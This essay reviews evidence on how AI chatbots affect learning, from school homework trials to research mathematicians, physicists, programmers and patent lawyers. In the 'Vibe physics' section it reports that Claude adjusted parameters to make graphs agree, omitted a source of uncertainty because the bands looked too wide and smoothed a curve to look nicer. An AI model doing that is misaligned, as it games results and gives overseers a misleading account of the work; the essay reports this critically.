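In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a widely read meta-analysis of 51 studies that reported large benefits of ChatGPT for students' performance. Six days later, other researchers posted a reanalysis of the same data that found substantial publication bias. The publisher retracted the article in April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Patrick O'Neill then examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education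 and found serious problems in all of them. NEPC, an education policy center in Colorado, quotes O'Neill's conclusion that "methodological failure is chronic" in the field.

### How a positive average can contain a harmful use

Even a perfectly measured average can mislead, because students who use the same chatbot differently can have opposite results. Suppose that exam marks have an SD of 15 and that 100 students practice with a chatbot. Eighty of them ask for explanations and score 4 points higher than they would have without it. The other 20 copy answers and score 6 points lower. The average change is

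(80 × 4 − 20 × 6) ÷ 100 = +2 points,

or about 0.13 SD. A trial would report a modest benefit, although the chatbot cost a fifth of the students 0.4 SD each.

Now suppose the same chatbot is available at home, where 60 students copy and 40 ask for explanations. The average becomes (40 × 4 − 60 × 6) ÷ 100 = −2 points. The effect on each kind of user has not changed, but the average benefit has become a loss because more students copied. In this example, the average is zero when 40% of students copy.

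Real trials seem to differ in this way. Few Middlebury students used ChatGPT only to write for them, while the Turkish students mostly used GPT Base to get answers. Averaging over trials can hide harm in the same way as averaging over students. If nine trials of well-designed tutors each show a gain of 0.3 SD and one trial of copying shows a loss of 0.2 SD, the average is a gain of 0.25 SD.

### The public dispute over harm

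In *The 50 Percent Problem*, Benjamin Riley (2026), who writes about AI and education, argues that chatbots harm pupils. He starts from Laurence Holt's claim that the gains reported for online mathematics programs often apply only to the 5% of students who use them as intended. Riley thinks chatbots have the opposite problem, because students need no persuading to use them. He relies mainly on the study of Chinese pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, and concludes that about half of all students had stopped doing their own homework and were learning less.

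This argument is a good reason not to apply the averages to homework, because an experiment in which a teacher plans the use of AI is weak evidence of what a pupil does with it in the evening. But Riley's numbers are too high. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026), the version he later wrote for the magazine Education Next, applies the 50% to pupils who had started using AI. About 80% had started, so that is about 40% of all pupils. The article still gives the fall in overall performance on the high-school entrance exam as 24%, but that was the loss among pupils who had used AI the longest. The loss across all users was about 7%.

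Heather Schwartz reaches a similar conclusion in *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most* (2026), a commentary for the research organization RAND. She has advised a committee of the Los Angeles school board that pupils should have no access to general-purpose chatbots or to the AI answers above Google's search results. Besides the Chinese study, she cites observers who visited 32 classrooms in seven states and saw pupils paste in Google's AI answer, usually without reading it. She thinks AI tutors designed not to give answers hold some promise, but that general-purpose chatbots "are hurting student learning right now".

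Researchers who report positive averages draw a different lesson. Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that generative AI may support mathematics learning, especially alongside regular teaching. Contractor and Reyes see their trial as proof that an ordinary chatbot can improve learning. Neither team claims that pupils benefit from using chatbots however they like, so they disagree with Riley and Heather Schwartz less than it seems.

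The main disagreement is over whether general-purpose chatbots are harmful in themselves. The Middlebury students used ordinary ChatGPT and learned more. In LLAMA LIMA, the average gain was about the same for unmodified tools (0.54 SD, from nine studies) as for modified ones (0.51 SD). These results are evidence against the claim that general-purpose chatbots are harmful in general.

These nine studies are weaker evidence about schoolchildren, the subject of Heather Schwartz's advice, because only four of them involved school pupils. One of the four is the Turkish trial, with 943 students. The other three had 60, 60 and 85, with reported gains of 1.62, 1.56 and 0.76 SD. A gain of 1.6 SD would lift an average pupil to about the 95th percentile, which is very hard to believe of any teaching method. The Turkish result is the better guide for a pupil who practices mathematics with an ordinary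 chatbot, and it is consistent with the fall in ALEKS test results that Rismanchian and colleagues found.

Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that a review of more than 800 studies of AI in schools found only 20 high-quality causal studies of learning. Riley cites the review against claims of benefit, but the small number of good studies is just as much a reason for caution about how many pupils are being harmed, and by how much.

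A long randomized trial of ordinary chatbots for mathematics homework would help most, but it is becoming harder to run because researchers would have to keep the control group from using tools that most pupils already have on their phones.

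## Research mathematicians, physicists and their students

Language models now do research in addition to homework. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The credit is disputed, as the mathematician Matt Baker recounts in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Earlier that year a GPT model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

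Researchers can therefore skip work that no chatbot could have done for them two years ago. Nobody seems to have run a trial that measures how this affects their understanding, so most of the evidence is testimony from senior mathematicians and physicists. They know the work well, but they all trained without language models and succeeded, so the evidence leaves out people who gave up under that training.

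### What a proof is for

Bill Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought mathematicians wanted more than to know which statements are true. When an undergraduate asked on the website MathOverflow what someone who was no Gauss could contribute to mathematics, Thurston replied, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He thought that even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly for the ideas people developed while trying to prove it. If he was right, mathematicians who let a language model find their proofs could miss some of that understanding, even if the model were reliable.

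David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes this reply and gives an example from his own research. Once he had the groundwork in place, he needed only a few pages to prove the theorem he considers his second best. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book.

Mathematicians still give jobs and prizes for theorems, because until recently nobody could prove a hard one without new ideas. Language models have weakened the link between proofs and new ideas. The company Math Inc used AI to produce a 200,000-line, computer-checked version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres, and Bessis complains that nobody can learn from it or build on it. He sees the same problem in students who copy their homework and get the answer without learning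 to think any better.

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, expect mathematicians to meet more and more proofs that nobody reached by human reasoning. They point out that a good proof also shows the reader which step is crucial, which steps are routine, and where else the idea might work. Someone who knows this about Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can adapt it to primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, but knowing only that a computer has accepted the proof isn't enough to do so.

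Not everyone's aim is to understand. Bessis grants that some mathematicians think the whole point is to solve unsolved problems. He also thinks it would be reasonable to build a fusion reactor on results about plasma that nobody will understand for a century. People who only need a result lose nothing by skipping the effort. The worry about learning applies to people who want to understand, or who will need to understand later.

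### The first research problem

Doctoral students have often started research with an open problem that their adviser expected to be fairly easy. Language models can now solve many of these problems, as the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) reports in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. He gave the model questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about adding whole numbers.

Adding every pair of numbers from the set 0, 1, 2, including each number with itself, gives five different sums, from 0 to 4. The set 0, 1, 3 gives six. Nathanson asked how large the numbers must be for a set of a given size to have a given number of different sums. His method in effect builds part of the set from powers of 2, which give as many different sums as possible but grow very fast. The first twenty, starting at 1, reach 524,288, while some other sets of 20 numbers whose sums are all different go no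 higher than 283. ChatGPT used a compact set of this kind instead, and in 17 minutes found a bound on the size of the numbers that nobody can improve by more than a constant factor.

Gowers remarks that the substitution looks obvious only after one has rewritten Nathanson's argument as a construction out of simple parts. A student who spent a week on the question might have learned to rewrite arguments this way and used the method on others. If she read ChatGPT's proof instead, she would learn that the compact set works but might never see why Nathanson missed it.

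Gowers then asked about sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had spent a summer on a closely related problem. He built some of his sets from chains like 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. The chains supply a known number of coincidences between sums, such as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, but their numbers grow quickly, and the twentieth in this chain is about 275 billion. ChatGPT replaced the chains with separate pairs, u and 4u, which supply about half as many coincidences but let the numbers grow far more slowly as the set gets larger. It found this idea and proved that it works in less than an hour. Rajagopal wrote that he would be very proud to have the idea after a week or two of thought.

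Gowers judged the result to be a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis in combinatorics. He concluded that advisers can no longer start students on relatively easy open problems, because a beginner now has to prove something that models can't prove on their own. He added that the beginner may use a model to help, and that things may be different in areas where people explore a group of related ideas without a fixed question.

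Students could still learn from gentle problems, however, just as undergraduates learn from exercises with known answers. If the expertise-reversal effect extends to research, a doctoral student should also learn less from a full solution than a beginner would, because she already knows more. But she has less reason to solve a gentle problem herself if ChatGPT can do it. Gowers says that solving an officially open problem is hugely encouraging to a new researcher, and she can't build a career on a result that anyone can get from ChatGPT in an afternoon.

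Gowers still thinks that struggling with hard problems is worthwhile, because people who solve them on their own gain an insight into problem solving that they can't get by reading other people's solutions. He expects them to be much better at solving problems with AI too, just as good programmers get more out of coding assistants. This is a plausible prediction from someone who has supervised many students, but he gives no evidence comparing researchers who solved hard problems themselves with those who didn't.

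Students may also lose practice that nobody thought of as training. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* gives the example of a professor who tests an idea with AI in minutes instead of handing it to a student for a week or a month. The student then misses a chance to learn how to turn a vague idea into a problem. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu's fear that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation", though he is enthusiastic about using it himself.

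### A physicist supervises a model

The most detailed account from physics is *Vibe physics* (2026), by Matthew Schwartz, a theorist at Harvard. In December 2025 he had the model Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a whole research calculation, giving it only written instructions. He chose a problem at the level of a second-year doctoral student that he was confident he could solve himself.

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. Near one value of the C-parameter, the usual approximations give nonsensical results, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there.

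Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft ready in three days. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make graphs agree instead of looking for the errors. In one graph with uncertainty bands, it had left out a source of uncertainty because the bands looked too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. The worst mistake was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't spot this right away and needed hours to be sure of it. Claude then fixed it after a short instruction.

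The paper took Schwartz two weeks. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. But the student would have learned a good deal in that time. Schwartz calls the grunt work of running simulations and fitting curves one of the main ways graduate students learn, and says he is relieved to hand it over.

### Who can find the wrong step

A simpler case shows why a formula borrowed from another problem is hard to notice. A block sliding down a frictionless ramp at an angle θ accelerates at g sin θ. Suppose a model uses this formula for a solid ball that rolls down the ramp. The units are right, the acceleration is zero on level ground, and it increases as the ramp gets steeper. But some of the ball's energy goes into spinning, so it accelerates only five sevenths as fast. A physicist who has worked out the motion of a rolling ball by hand will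 notice that the formula ignores the spin, but a student who has only read the model's solutions may well not.

Gowers would have had to study Rajagopal's paper carefully before he could read ChatGPT's harder proof, so he sent the proof to Nathanson, who passed it on to Rajagopal. Rajagopal, a student, could judge the ideas as well as the individual lines because he had spent a summer building sets of the same kind.

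Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, imagines two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, who each get a project that should take a year. Alice reads papers pencil in hand, gets confused, writes bad code and fixes it. Bob has an AI agent summarize the papers, debug the code and write the article. Both publish a sound paper, and their adviser sees no difference between their years. But Alice can now sense when a graph is wrong, while Bob is still a beginner without his agent. The essayist thinks Schwartz caught Claude's errors only because he had done such calculations by hand for decades, and so "the supervision is the physics". In the essayist's view, if Bob had supervised Claude, the paper would have been wrong and he wouldn't have known.

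Alice and Bob are invented, and the essayist decided that Bob learned nothing. A real student would pick up something from a year of summaries, explanations and weekly meetings. The adviser could also find out a lot about what Bob understands by asking him to derive one of his results at the blackboard.

The essayist also doubts that a beginner can tell productive friction from tedious work, and this claim is harder to answer. A beginner may not find out which afternoon of debugging taught her something until years later, when she is working on a different problem. This matters because many people who defend productive friction are happy to let a model do the tedious parts, such as the software installation in John Wu's example.

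In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a panel discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that Gauss might have missed a pattern in the primes if he hadn't compiled long tables of them by hand. Gauss noticed that the frequency of primes near a number is about 1 divided by the number's natural logarithm. For example, there are 135 primes between 1,000 and 2,000, and 112 between 9,000 and 10,000. Dividing 1,000 by the natural logarithm of the number in the middle of each range gives about 137 and 109. Kontorovich would still accept the loss of such discoveries in exchange for the technology. Gauss could also have found the pattern in a machine-made table if he had studied it as closely, but people who get a table in a second may not look at it for long.

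Someone who can't check a model's calculation can ask another model to do it. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work. The two models caught many errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms. Etingof recommends giving a proof to a second model before spending time on it, but warns that agreement between models is not strong evidence that the proof is correct, because they can share training data and make similar mistakes.

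Mathematicians can often use a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to look for a wrong step. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. For example, Lean takes 2 − 3 to be 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. Andrew Sutherland, who wrote parts of Etingof's guide, says that checking the statement takes some understanding of the system, but much less than writing the proof would.

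Detecting errors is therefore a weaker reason for long training in mathematics than in physics, where researchers seldom have a formal proof to check. This reason will weaken further if models make fewer mistakes. The Ergosphere essayist disagrees, arguing that better models will only widen the range of problems that need a competent supervisor. Thurston's reason doesn't depend on who is right, because a mathematician can fail to understand even a correct proof.

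### What trained researchers gain

Trained researchers report benefits from models, but of very different sizes. Baker has used AI to prove new theorems, write software and proofread, and above all to understand ideas that interest him. Schwartz says AI sped up his research tenfold. Aaron Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, puts his own gain at no more than about 15%. Models help him write code, draw diagrams and find papers faster, but these tasks never took much of his time. He is limited mainly by how well he understands the mathematics, which depends largely on how long he has spent thinking about it, alone or with other mathematicians.

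Pixton finds models poor at explaining papers, because they either bury the main point in details or leave out essential conditions. He finds them better at telling him whether he has missed something simple. To ask, he first has to write a question that makes sense on its own, which is close to self-explanation and often clears up his confusion before he sends anything.

He has also lost time. In one case, a model gave him a four-step proof. The first step contained a useful observation he had not made, but the other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand and repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself.

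All of these speed-ups are the researchers' own estimates. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

There is also a good case that models can help researchers learn more. Etingof argues that mathematicians skip many computations and examples that would have taught them something because they don't seem worth the trouble, and that they will work out more examples if a model can write the program in minutes. Kontorovich points out that a student who doesn't know what a word means used to wait days for office hours and can now ask a model immediately. Bessis expects models to make frontier ideas easier to grasp, so that bold young mathematicians can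 explore new fields, much as samplers and sequencers opened up music.

Experts can also learn from a model's work. A week after a GPT model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, mathematicians used the techniques from its solution to settle the sum-product problem. They had spent years in the field, though, so they probably knew what to look for in the solution.

Directing a model is also a skill. Schwartz had models break his project into 102 tasks, and had Claude write a summary of each in its own file, because Claude worked better with notes it could look up. He also learned to ask for checks repeatedly, since Claude tended to stop after finding one error. A student could learn these habits fairly quickly. But the instruction that saved the paper was to derive a new "jet function", the part of the formula that describes narrow sprays of particles, and a student probably could not learn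 to give that instruction without learning the physics.

On the Quanta Magazine panel, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University predicted that the wisest students will learn faster with AI, while many others will think they understand things they don't. Kontorovich described exam scores with two peaks, one for students who ask AI to explain what confuses them and one for students who have it do their homework. He gave no figures, and the first group may have been stronger to begin with.

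Young mathematicians who followed Etingof's advice would be in the first group. He tells beginners to try a problem before asking AI to solve it, or to ask for hints first, and says that the less experience they have, the more important it is to struggle. He opposes using AI on exercises set by an adviser, which he compares to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. He lets students ask a model to suggest research questions, but says they should show them to an adviser or another expert before working on any, because a beginner may not be able to tell which are good. He also expects students to be able to explain anything in their papers on the spot, which Bob could not do.

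### Experiments with programmers and lawyers

The closest experiments tested professionals in other fields. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly assigned some of them to use AI. According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of practice in elite skill training, the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, a loss of 0.74 SD. That would move an average developer to about the 23rd percentile. They also didn't finish the learning task significantly faster. Because the sample was small, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

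The developers who handed the work to the AI had the lowest scores. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who asked it to explain the code it had written did better than those who handed over the work or who debugged by asking it repeatedly. The developers chose how to use the AI, so the more interested ones may have asked for more explanations. They already knew how to program, but on average AI still impaired their learning of a new library. General training may therefore offer little protection when a professional is learning something new, as researchers often are.

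David Autor, an economist at MIT, led a longer experiment with patent lawyers and registered the plan in advance (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*). About two thirds of the lawyers would get a specialized AI tool for their daily work and training in how to use it. Each lawyer would draft parts of a patent from an inventor's notes and correct two sample drafts, then do similar tasks three months later. Experts who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would grade the work.

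The Signal, a newsletter, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 firms took part. Lawyers with the AI tool did better work than those without it, by 0.34 SD after ten days and 0.38 SD after ninety, and the junior lawyers gained the most. On a final test without AI, the lawyers who had used the tool were still 0.32 SD ahead. This lasting gain was concentrated among the senior lawyers, who were 0.45 SD ahead. Juniors who had used the tool had both more good results and more poor ones than juniors who had not. Contractor and Reyes likewise report that unassisted performance improved among seniors but not among juniors. Autor and his colleagues suggest that people may need basic expertise before they can turn help from AI into lasting ability.

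This is the best evidence for the senior mathematicians' view that AI is safer for people who are already trained. But the groups were small (the plan had allowed for up to 350 lawyers), so the gap between seniors and juniors could partly be chance. The juniors also did not clearly lose skill on average. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who had used AI to work out legal rules from sources did better on later work without it.

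Programming is closer to mathematics than law is, because a single wrong symbol can ruin a program or a proof. But a crash or an error message often alerts a programmer to a mistake, and a handwritten proof gives no such signal. The developers were also learning one library, whereas a doctoral student spends years on a subject. Patent drafting has no single correct answer, and the graders were to score qualities such as clarity and legal strength from 1 to 5. Even the junior lawyers already did this work for a living.

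Neither experiment tested whether people could choose a good problem or notice that a formula belonged to a different physical system. To find out, researchers would have to follow doctoral students for several years and test them without a model. Gowers points out that someone starting a doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2029 at the earliest, and guesses that mathematical research will have changed beyond recognition by then.
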